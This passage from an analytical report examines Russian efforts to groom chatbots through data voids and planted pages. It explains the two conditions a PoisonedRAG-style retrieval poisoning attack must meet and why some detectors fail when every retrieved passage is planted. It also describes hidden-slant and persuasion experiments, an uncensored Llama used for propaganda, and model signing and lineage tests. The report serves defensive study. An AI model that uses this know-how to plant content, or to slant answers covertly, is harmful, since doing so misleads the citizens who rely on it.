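Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that poor sources dominate the search results. None of their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced a Pravda citation. The citations came from questions such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if grooming worked, Pravda links should have appeared for all kinds of questions. They also doubt that the network targets data voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

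Pages from a network that copies everything will still surface mainly on topics nobody else has written about, so these data voids and deliberate planting can work together. The lack of other sources explains where planted pages succeed, but not why someone published them.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, an October 2026 report from the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately tested data voids by asking models about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets have barely covered or ignored. The closed Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70 percent of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 percent of its 128. Because the researchers chose topics with little coverage, these rates don't measure how often the models repeat such claims in ordinary use. "Repeated" also includes answers that named the source or cast doubt on the claim. Mistral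 presented the claim as true in 48 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 34 percent of all its answers. Claude did so in 28 percent, or about 20 percent of all its answers.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from a flat yes to finding no evidence. An auditor who asked only once could have reported any of those answers as Mistral's position.

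A void can also last less than a day. On 20 October 2026, a fake video falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating the accusation the next morning, before there was an authoritative rebuttal. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group, but it is unclear whether the group was targeting chatbots.

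The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), was done for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga and covers 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave during Latvia's parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6 percent of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1 percent of those citations. Most came from overt state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids do not easily explain the pattern. The rate did not rise before the vote, and the researchers therefore attribute the pattern more to how the assistants choose sources than to any coordinated campaign.

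Even when a topic is well documented in Latvian, a Russian speaker who searches for it can get results full of Moscow's outlets, so it may make more sense to look for data voids in each language separately. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between languages, but tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. A ministry that serves a Russian-speaking minority would need to test in Russian.

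| Study | Answers | Questions | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 15 false claims, each put three ways | claim repeated, even with a caveat | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 13 yes-or-no questions, 10 of them narrow | claim confirmed | 5% |
| GDI | 128 per model | claims with little or no mainstream coverage | claim repeated, even with doubts | 70% and 71% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | the war in Ukraine, neutral to hostile | Russian state source cited | 18% |
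| FDD | about 180 questions | Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | "state-aligned" source cited | 57% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | Latvian election | hostile-state source cited | 4.0% to 34.6%, by language |

### What a planted text must do

Laboratory experiments show more exactly how a planted page controls an answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on systems that answer from a fixed collection of texts. In these systems, a program called a retriever converts the question and every text into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. The system then gives the model the *k* texts with the highest scores, usually five in these tests.

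A planted text *P* must meet two conditions for a question *q*:

- the retrieval condition: *P* scores high enough to be among the *k* texts that the model receives;
- the generation condition: a model that receives *P* alone gives the attacker's answer to *q*.

Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a collection of 2.7 million, and the model gave the chosen false answer to 97 of 100 questions. Each planted text had one part to get it retrieved and another to make the model give the false answer. The attack required no access to the collection and no queries to the model or the retriever.

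Texts that met only one condition did much worse. When the planted text only repeated the question, the retriever picked it every time, but the false answer appeared just 3 percent of the time. When the text contained the false statement with nothing added to make retrieval more likely, the retriever picked fewer than half the copies, and the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time. On another set of questions, such texts succeeded every time. An ordinary propaganda article on the right subject may therefore work without special engineering.

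These tests used short factual questions and models from 2023, and the attackers supplied as many texts as the model would read. *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes a later attack that needed only one planted text and succeeded on 95 to 97 percent of questions. It also describes a benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems based on Claude resisted markedly better than others, so a ministry's choice of model matters as well as its choice of search.

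### Five passages drawn at random

A simplified case shows why the same planted pages can be harmless on one topic and decisive on another. Suppose a service draws five passages at random from the pages relevant to a question. There are 200 such pages, and someone has planted 10 of them. The chance that all five passages are sound is

(190/200) × (189/199) × (188/198) × (187/197) × (186/196) ≈ 0.77,

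so the chance of drawing at least one planted page is about 23 percent. The chance that planted pages make up at least three of the five is below one in a thousand.

Now suppose the question concerns an obscure village, and only 12 relevant pages exist, including the 10 planted ones. Only two pages are sound, so at least three of the five passages must be planted, and all five are planted in about 32 percent of draws.

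The majority matters because Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often as the number of planted texts among the five retrieved passages rose, and very often once most of the five were planted. If only one was planted, a model could still answer correctly from the other four.

Search engines rank pages by relevance and often by reputation, not at random, so they may push all 10 planted pages far down a list of 200, or put one at the top. Viginum reports that the Pravda network uses search engine optimisation to raise its pages in the results. In the PoisonedRAG experiment, five planted texts took nearly all the places in the retrieved results, although millions of other texts were available.

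### Defences inside the system

Zou and colleagues tried several simple defences. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate from 97 to 87 percent. Removing duplicate texts changed nothing, and a filter for unnatural writing did not separate planted texts from ordinary ones. Giving the model more passages helped once they outnumbered the planted texts.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested newer defences in October, mainly on the open-weight Llama 3 8B. A detector that looked for unusual search scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the five retrieved passages was planted. It caught none when all five were planted, probably because no passage then stood out from the rest. This matters for data voids, where most of the retrieved passages may be planted.

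TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts between them, did better. An AI judge found that, with one planted passage, the undefended model endorsed the false answer to 35 of 100 questions in one set and 42 in another. TrustRAG reduced these to 11 and 7. But when the researchers counted all answers that contained the false claim, the first set showed no improvement, with 60 such answers both with and without TrustRAG. Many of TrustRAG's answers mentioned the claim in order to reject it. NewsGuard and its critics disagreed over a similar scoring question.

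The simplest defence, an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, made things worse when Dahal and Xiong added it. Endorsements rose from 35 to 61 and from 42 to 55. A ministry that adds such an instruction to its system prompt should test whether it helps.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) offers a mathematical limit on how far planted passages can shift the result. It combines the retrieved passages and follows the majority, so it should work only while most of them are sound. *RAGuard* (2026) filters out false passages but does not cover attacks that flood a collection with irrelevant documents to crowd out useful ones. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) summarises earlier benchmark results in which combined defences beat single ones but still left some risk.

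### The deployer who plants nothing

A government that runs its own service has a simpler option, which is to limit the index (the collection that the search draws on). If the index holds only government pages, all five passages will come from the government for every question.

Suppose a citizen asks whether a new pension law has left pensioners better off. The labour ministry's page reports that the average pension rose 3 percent. A newspaper has calculated that prices rose 8 percent over the same period, but it is not in the index. The model gives the 3 percent figure and links to the ministry's page. The link works, the page contains the figure, and the figure is correct. But the average pension now buys almost 5 percent less (1.03 / 1.08 ≈ 0.95).

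An incomplete answer can pass a citation check, which measures only whether the cited page supports each statement. If a fair answer needs six facts and the official pages contain only three of them, an answer with those three scores 3 out of 3 for support but 3 out of 6 for completeness. Nobody can calculate the completeness score from the index alone, because the index doesn't contain the missing facts.

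The defences against poisoning would not help either, because no passage is planted and the five passages agree with each other. A fingerprint of the weights would match the developer's, and the system prompt might contain nothing objectionable. The model may have learned about inflation in training and mention it, but deployers often tell a model to answer only from the documents it receives. This is a sensible way to reduce invented answers, but here it also stops the model from adding what the passages leave out.

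There are good reasons for a narrow index. The wording of a statute should come from the official text, and a service that never searches the open web will never cite the Pravda network. But the less independent the official sources are, the more one-sided the service's answers become. America.gov contradicted the president using only federal websites, because bodies such as the National Archives keep their own records. In a country where the statistics office, the courts and the archives all follow the government's account, a service restricted to official sources would give users only that account.

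### Exclusion lists, labels, a published index and better coverage

Exclusion lists are the most common proposal, and they work for the sites they include. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to avoid, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude still agreed with the claims in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to show that the list had an effect. The same claims also appear on sites that no list includes. Maristany de las Casas saw ChatGPT cite an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted, and NewsGuard points out that the Pravda network keeps adding domains.

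Even lists with legal force have had limited effect. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reported in September that Reporters Without Borders had found most chatbots still gave users access to sanctioned outlets. Maristany de las Casas wants the European Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply to chatbots. On a government's own service, whoever maintains the list can also add domestic critics to it, and a long enough exclusion list has the same effect as an index of official sources.

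Labels leave a source in place and show the reader who is behind it. Chatbots seldom provide labels now. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the assistants rarely identified state sources, although their answers were generally factual. In the Harvard audit, only one of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites explicitly flagged a site as a source of disinformation.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU sanctions. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reports that about 17 percent of answers treated the group's claims as legitimate or endorsed them, and another 31 percent discussed the subject without mentioning the sanctions. Mistral replied that Demos had tested a raw model without the safeguards of its finished product, and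 OpenAI said that its model had been available only to developers. This makes the result more relevant to a ministry, because a downloaded model also comes without the safeguards of the developer's finished product.

Models are not yet reliable enough to write the labels. When FDD asked Claude to pick out the state-aligned outlets from a list, Claude missed Iran's Press TV and added a Cuban agency that was not on the list. People would have to maintain the labels and defend their categories in disputes like the one over Al Jazeera. On a government service, the labels should also cover the government's own pages. In the pension example, they would have shown the citizen that every source was a government body.

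A published index would let outsiders count how many independent sources it contains and notice when a critical report disappears. With an open-weight model, they could also run a reference copy on the ministry's index and then on a wider one. If the inflation figure appeared only with the wider index, the choice of sources would be the cause. The ministry would need to publish its ranking method too, since a report that always ranks sixth never reaches a model that receives only five passages. Keeping the index secret would offer little protection against attackers, since PoisonedRAG succeeded 97 percent of the time without any view of the collection.

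Alyukov and colleagues put more weight on filling the voids. In the example of the obscure village, adding 48 reliable pages would bring the total to 60 and cut the chance that most of the retrieved pages are planted from 100 percent to about 3 percent. The chance of retrieving at least one planted page would still be 61 percent. AI systems must also be able to access the reliable coverage. FDD cites a study in which 71 percent of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages, while state media are usually free to read.

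Some voids will remain, because newspapers do not report that a village has not changed hands. In those cases a chatbot can at least warn that it found only one side's account, as Claude did about Volnoye. This warning requires a search that could have found the other side's account. New reporting also cannot improve a ministry's answers if the ministry's search index excludes the newspapers.

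## Effects of slanted AI text on readers

There appears to be no published test of whether slanted answers from a government's own chatbot change what people believe or do. The nearest evidence comes from propaganda websites that use language models, experiments in which a chatbot influences people's opinions, and research on how citizens use government chatbots. In the largest experiment, talking to a chatbot moved political opinions by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The propaganda sites mainly show that AI lets an operator publish more, and they provide little evidence about whether readers believed the content.

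### CopyCop's own models

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news sites. It set up more than 300 sites between January and September 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Most pose as local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France and Germany. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, believes that John Mark Dougan, the American who spoke in Moscow of changing "worldwide AI", very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. When the *New York Times* reported on an earlier group of sites, Dougan said that he owned them but denied that they were part of a Russian operation (Recorded Future, 2024).

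The network uses a language model to rewrite articles from real news outlets. Recorded Future thinks that it now runs its own "uncensored" version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 8B, altered to refuse less. The evidence is circumstantial but comes from several places:

- One article still contained a note from the model that its knowledge ended in January 2023, close to the March 2023 date for Llama 3 8B.
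- In a French television interview, Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine.
- At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he mentioned an uncensored Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.

The exact model is a guess. Recorded Future names two likely versions, partly because they were the most popular uncensored ones. It is unclear whether Dougan ever trained a model on TASS articles, but the Llama 2 experiment with Chinese state news suggests that such training could work and that the computing would cost very little. The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU paid for Dougan's servers.

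A network that runs its own model does not need a supplier's permission. An earlier site, DC Weekly, used a closed model from OpenAI, which could have banned the account. Recorded Future advises AI companies to watch for such use, but Meta cannot monitor or recall a copy of Llama on someone else's server.

Running a small altered model may also have drawbacks. Some CopyCop pages contained model output requesting clearer instructions, and Recorded Future suggests that uncensoring the model had made it worse at following instructions. But DC Weekly published similar output while using OpenAI's model, so carelessness alone may explain the text on the CopyCop pages. Open-weight models have also improved greatly since Llama 3 8B.

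### DC Weekly before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*), measured how AI changed DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. The site helped spread a false story that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Until September 2023, it mostly copied articles from RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit. Around 20 September, it began using OpenAI's model to rewrite articles, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. Some articles still contained notes about the instructions, such as to criticize American support for Ukraine.

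The team collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before. To measure range, the team used a statistical model to estimate each article's share of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of those shares, which is higher when an article is spread over more topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The site also wrote more about guns and crime, even after the team accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Other things may have changed at the same time, and the new sources alone could explain some of the wider range.

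The team showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site adopted AI and ten published after. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish more articles without a measurable loss of persuasiveness or credibility. Current open-weight models can easily rewrite news, so this result should apply to them too.

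In an earlier experiment described by Stanford HAI, researchers took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, and had a model write new ones on the same subjects for a survey of 8,221 Americans. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) reports that about 44 percent of those who read the AI-written propaganda agreed with its claim, compared with 24 percent of those who read nothing.

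In both surveys, researchers showed people the articles, but a real propaganda site has to attract its own readers, and CopyCop has often failed to. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the network's new AI-written articles had received almost no attention on social media. CopyCop set up 35 American sites in January 2025, and by September only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The stories that do spread are mostly staged interviews and faked videos that friendly influencers promote. The AI-written articles serve mainly to make the sites look real.

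### Training a model not to write propaganda

Jose and colleagues examined how models write propaganda and whether training can stop them. They asked three models to write propaganda supporting each of 1,000 claims from news articles. A classifier whose labels largely matched those of human experts labelled 99 percent of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77 percent of those from the open-weight Llama 3.1. All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and patriotic appeals than human propagandists did.

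When a system prompt told GPT-4o not to produce propaganda, 99 percent of its articles still qualified as propaganda. Training Llama 3.1 to prefer neutral articles over propaganda articles on the same claims worked much better. The most effective training method, ORPO, cut the share of articles that were propaganda from 77 to 10 percent and the average number of manipulative techniques per article from 24.1 to 1.8.

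This training could help a developer that rents out access to its model, but anyone who downloads the weights can reverse the training or use an older copy. The classifier also looks for emotional language, so the trained model could still pass the test with a calm answer that leaves out a court ruling. Such omissions are the greater concern for an explanatory model.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

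*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 open and closed models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in average final rating between people whom the model tried to persuade and a control group that had no such conversation. This difference averaged 9.4 points across all conditions. The average doesn't show what share of people changed their minds, because many small shifts can produce the same average as a few large ones.

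The team varied the models' size, training and instructions separately. They counted a claim as accurate if an AI model with web search scored it above 50 out of 100. They had checked this model against professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in the original training | +1.6 points | higher among models with the same later training |
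| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Open-weight Llama 3.1, choosing the most persuasive of 12 or more replies | +2.3 points | −2.2 percentage points |
| Open-weight Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 percentage points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points over a basic instruction | 62% instead of 78% for the newer GPT-4o |
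| Information about the user | +0.4 points | no separate figure |

Size therefore mattered less than what developers and deployers did with a finished model. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9 when the team added the system for choosing replies. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the user's mind. With this system, Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

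This method left the small model's weights unchanged, so the file would still match its developer's signature. But the method was not wholly open, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned through OpenAI on 56,283 conversations. A ministry that wanted to avoid outside suppliers would need to train an open-weight model to replace it, and the study did not test how well that would work.

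Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. On average, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, but pushing models to produce more claims also made them less accurate. The most persuasive combination had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since the largest Llama model made more false claims when told to invent information but was no more persuasive. A deployer could therefore persuade people with true facts that all support one side.

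About 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. Newer models may be more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

### Assistants with a hidden slant

Hackenburg's team instructed the models to argue for a position, whereas an explanatory model would seem only to inform. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to that situation in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They had 299 American Democrats and Republicans use a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no deliberate slant, without telling them which. All three chatbots were GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with different hidden instructions. This method works equally well on an open-weight model.

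In one task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They then asked a chatbot about each subject and gave their opinion again. On subjects that liberals usually favor, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger conservative shift by about 4.2 among Democrats and 4.1 among Republicans, compared with the neutral chatbot (log-odds coefficients of 1.44 and 1.42). The liberal chatbot had no additional effect on these subjects because the neutral one had already moved both groups in a liberal direction.

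In the other task, participants divided a city's money among four services and then discussed the budget with the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one raised education by 5.0 and cut public safety by 6.6. People who noticed the slant were influenced about as much as those who did not. The team measured opinions immediately afterwards, so it is unknown how long the changes lasted.

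A slanted writing aid can shift its users' opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to finish their sentences. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the issues. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions moved about half a point toward the AI's position on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept its suggestions. The suggestions shifted opinions more than showing people ready-made arguments did.

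Repeated use may increase the influence of slanted AI text. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, 318 people received biased responses about an election three times from a simulated assistant. The study's measure of the shift in voting preferences rose from 72.1 percent after the first exposure to 98.6 percent after the third, while preferences in the control group did not change significantly. This measure is not the share of people who changed their vote, so it cannot be compared with the other results. The increase is still relevant to a service that citizens consult for years.

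### Warnings and labels

The evidence on warnings is mixed, but telling people that AI wrote a message made no significant difference to its persuasiveness in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, where the messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people before or after they wrote with a biased AI aid also failed to prevent its influence. One reason may be that people had written the slanted views themselves.

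Warnings helped in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants got a general warning before they talked to a model that was trying to change their beliefs, and the warning offered some protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found, in a study of 2,144 Americans, that ChatGPT persuaded participants less if they had been told that its training data favored the party they opposed.

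But in that experiment, ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful while correcting people's misconceptions about economics. Distrust therefore made people more resistant to accurate information as well as to misleading information. Warning users of a government chatbot about a particular omission would be more useful than giving them a general reason to distrust it, but someone outside the government would first have to find the omission.

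### A government's name on the chatbot

None of these experiments put a government's name on the chatbot, and no study appears to isolate the effect of doing so. The closest direct evidence comes from an early trial of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the British government's website. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of wrong answers because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. The report does not give the number of such users, and the trial did not compare the chatbot with the same one under another name.

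Surveys give an incomplete picture of how far people trust government-run AI. In Singapore, *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) asked people to rate their trust in different fact-checkers on a seven-point scale. Average trust was 5.45 for the government, 5.01 for news outlets and 4.51 for AI systems, but the survey did not cover AI systems run by the government. In a Canadian study summarised by Digital Government Hub (2025), nearly half of respondents preferred a government chatbot to Google's or Bing's, mainly because they assumed its information would be current and authoritative. In Estonia, *When citizens meet the chatbot* found no relationship between trust in government and willingness to use a government chatbot. People may therefore use such a service for convenience even if they distrust the government behind it.

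A suitable experiment would need four groups. Two would receive a slanted answer and two a balanced one, and within each pair, one group would see a government's name and the other a company's. If *S* and *B* are the average opinions after slanted and balanced answers, the effect of the government's name on the influence of the slant would be

(*S*_government − *B*_government) − (*S*_company − *B*_company).

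If opinions are scored so that higher numbers mean closer agreement with the slant, a positive result would mean that the government's name made the slant more effective. A negative result would mean that the name made readers more wary. The result probably depends on the country, since readers may trust one government's tax office and fear another's interior ministry.

### From a political argument to one practical question

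Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, whose conversations with the persuasive models averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Few people use a government chatbot this way. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people in the web trial asked 23,838 questions, or about 2.4 each, on topics such as tax, benefits and visas. The service runs on Anthropic's closed Claude models, although the team also tested open ones.

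A single answer can influence opinion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 percent, more persuasive than reading one 200-word message, so the message alone must have had an effect of about 7 points (2.94 / 0.41). But the model had written the message to persuade, and most practical questions are not about opinions.

With practical questions, the greater danger is that people act on a bad answer. Suppose someone asks how to pay a fine, and the answer gives the steps but leaves out the right to appeal. The person pays without learning that they could have appealed. A survey of political opinions would show no change, although the omission benefited the government. LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, found a similar problem in an ordinary tax answer from GOV.UK Chat. Later lines told the user to check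 an income threshold, but someone who read only the first line could have reached the wrong conclusion. That answer was not politically slanted, but a slanted one could exploit the same habit of reading only the first line. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the International AI Safety Report also found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems.

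### Reach, distrust and people who want an answer

Sceptics doubt that AI propaganda changes much outside experiments. Most of it reaches few people, and much of it is poor. NBC News reported in *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) that the research company Graphika studied nine influence operations that used AI and found that they often used it badly. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot. The experiment with warnings about ChatGPT suggests that people who distrust a source are harder to persuade, and many citizens distrust their government.

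The argument about reach is weaker for an explanatory model, because its users come to it with a question. CopyCop has to persuade strangers to read an article, while a ministry's chatbot can be the first place people look for a form or a deadline. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about 81 percent of first questions about the obscure subjects asked what the subject was, and about 6 percent of participants wanted the model's opinion. Models are likely to answer questions about what something is with the kind of factual claims that made them persuasive in the British experiments. When the same people divided the city's budget, 48 percent asked for the model's opinion and 20 percent for facts, so people who consult a chatbot about a decision may also want its advice.

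A national service would receive many political questions even if they were a small share of its conversations. At the 1.7 percent rate that Waight and colleagues estimated for Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations, a service with 10 million conversations a month would have 170,000 political ones.

Distrust is a better reason to expect small effects, at least where people have alternatives. Someone who doubts the government's account of an election can ask another chatbot or read a newspaper. Distrust protects readers less when the state blocks other sources, or when they have no prior opinion on a subject and see no reason for suspicion, as with a new pension rule.

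## Signatures, lineage tests and attestation: proving which model answers

Suppose a ministry announces that its chatbot, which explains laws and elections, runs an unmodified public model. A citizen has only the chat window. A journalist can send the chatbot many questions and run a reference copy, an unaltered download of the model, on a rented computer. An inspector with legal powers can enter the server room and demand files. Each can check a different part of the claim. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't cover the system prompt or the documents the chatbot retrieves.

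### Hashing and signing

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how to sign a model, which consists of many files. A program hashes every file and lists each path and hash in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In the format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, one signature covers all the listed files, which can include weights, configuration files and datasets. Configuration files can contain default instructions to the model, so checking only the weights could miss a sentence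 that someone had added to those instructions.

Anyone checking a signature also needs to know whose key made it. Sigstore, a free signing service, can tie a signature to an online account, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how users check that the identity they expect signed a model. The service records signings in a public log whose entries cannot be deleted. The project's page on the Python package index (PyPI), *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, advises developers to watch the log for signatures they did not make.

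PoisonGPT was published under a misspelling of a real developer's name. Checking the signer's identity would have exposed it, but not if the user had copied the misspelt name into the check, because an impostor can sign its own files. A valid signature also does not rule out a slant that the developer trained into the model, as with DeepSeek-R1's answers about Taiwan.

The inspector can hash the files on the ministry's disk and compare them with the developer's manifest. A match proves that those files are unmodified, but not that the chatbot uses them, since the server could load another model or send political questions to a different machine. The journalist can run the same check on any copy the ministry publishes, but a match there proves even less about the live service. The citizen can't use either check to find out which model produced the answer on the screen.

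### Training records

If the hashes differ, someone has changed the file, but the hashes don't show how. When a ministry admits that it adapted a model, training records can show what it did. A useful record lists, for each step, the settings and the hashes of the starting model, the training data and the result. An inspector could read the data and, if the job was small, repeat it. For example, retraining Llama 2 on Chinese state news needed only hours of computing. The new model might not match the original bit for bit, but the two should give similar answers.

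Such records settled a dispute in South Korea in January 2026. The government was supporting a startup, Upstage, to build a domestic model from scratch, which according to KoreaTechDesk meant starting from random weights and keeping a complete record of training. Ko Suk-hyun, who heads another company, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. He had found that the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale signals inside a model, were 96.8 percent similar.

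The next day, Upstage streamed a session on YouTube in which it showed logs, intermediate versions of the model and a curve of the model's prediction error. The error began high and fell gradually, as it should for a model that starts from random weights. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that Ko apologised a day later.

Ko's figure was weak evidence for a mathematical reason. He used cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers. LayerNorm parameters typically start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so any two such lists point in roughly the same direction. For two unrelated lists with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the similarity is about

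μ² / (μ² + σ²).

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.18, this gives 0.97, so two independent models could easily reach Ko's figure. According to Asia Business Daily, Upstage also pointed out that the parameters in question make up only about 0.0004 percent of the model.

These records have limited value because the party under suspicion writes them. A ministry would find it hard to forge months of consistent checkpoints for a model with 100 billion parameters, but it could easily leave one short fine-tuning job out of its log. A ministry that claims to have changed nothing would have an empty log whether or not the claim is true.

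### Lineage tests

A lineage test compares the weights of two models to establish whether one descends from the other. It helps when hashes differ for a possibly innocent reason, such as quantisation, or when someone presents a foreign model as their own. In September 2026 HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company, announced a "100% Saudi" model. The Chinese outlet Huxiu reported that commenters noticed it had exactly as many parameters as MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model, and that the man who announced it then confirmed that HUMAIN had built on M3. Developers had earlier found DeepSeek's name in a configuration file of a model from the Japanese company Rakuten. A more careful company could remove such clues but would find it harder to disguise the weights.

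*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models were trained independently. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order. If two developers train models from separate random starts, unit 17 in one has no special relation to unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning doesn't change this order. The test pairs every unit in one model with its closest match in the other and measures whether the pairs line up by position. For independent models every ordering is equally likely, so the test gives the exact probability of an alignment at least this close arising by chance.

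Among 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs, the test found all 69 related pairs. Their p-values were too small for the computer to represent. The test still linked Llemma to Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training. A ministry's fine-tuning would use a tiny fraction of that data.

Reordering the units after training defeats this version of the test without changing any of the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that realigns the units first. It reliably separated related from unrelated models, but it does not give exact probabilities. Neither version detects distillation, because a model that learns from another's outputs can start from its own random weights. A ministry's model could learn its political answers from DeepSeek-R1 and still be classified as independent.

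*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) turns several published methods into a free tool. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of all 15 gigabytes, and compares this sample with 37 base models. In a test on real models, it named the right parent in all 13 cases. It also raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models, though that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3 percent.

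The tool also reports how similar unrelated models usually are. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927, which Huawei denied. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. Ko's 96.8 percent also lacked such a comparison.

The tool misclassified Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, as a quantised copy because fine-tuning had barely changed the weights (their similarity was 0.9998). It could make the same mistake with a short political fine-tune. If the ministry says that it only quantised the model, a better test is to quantise the public original with the same software and settings and compare the hashes.

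### Fingerprints planted by the developer

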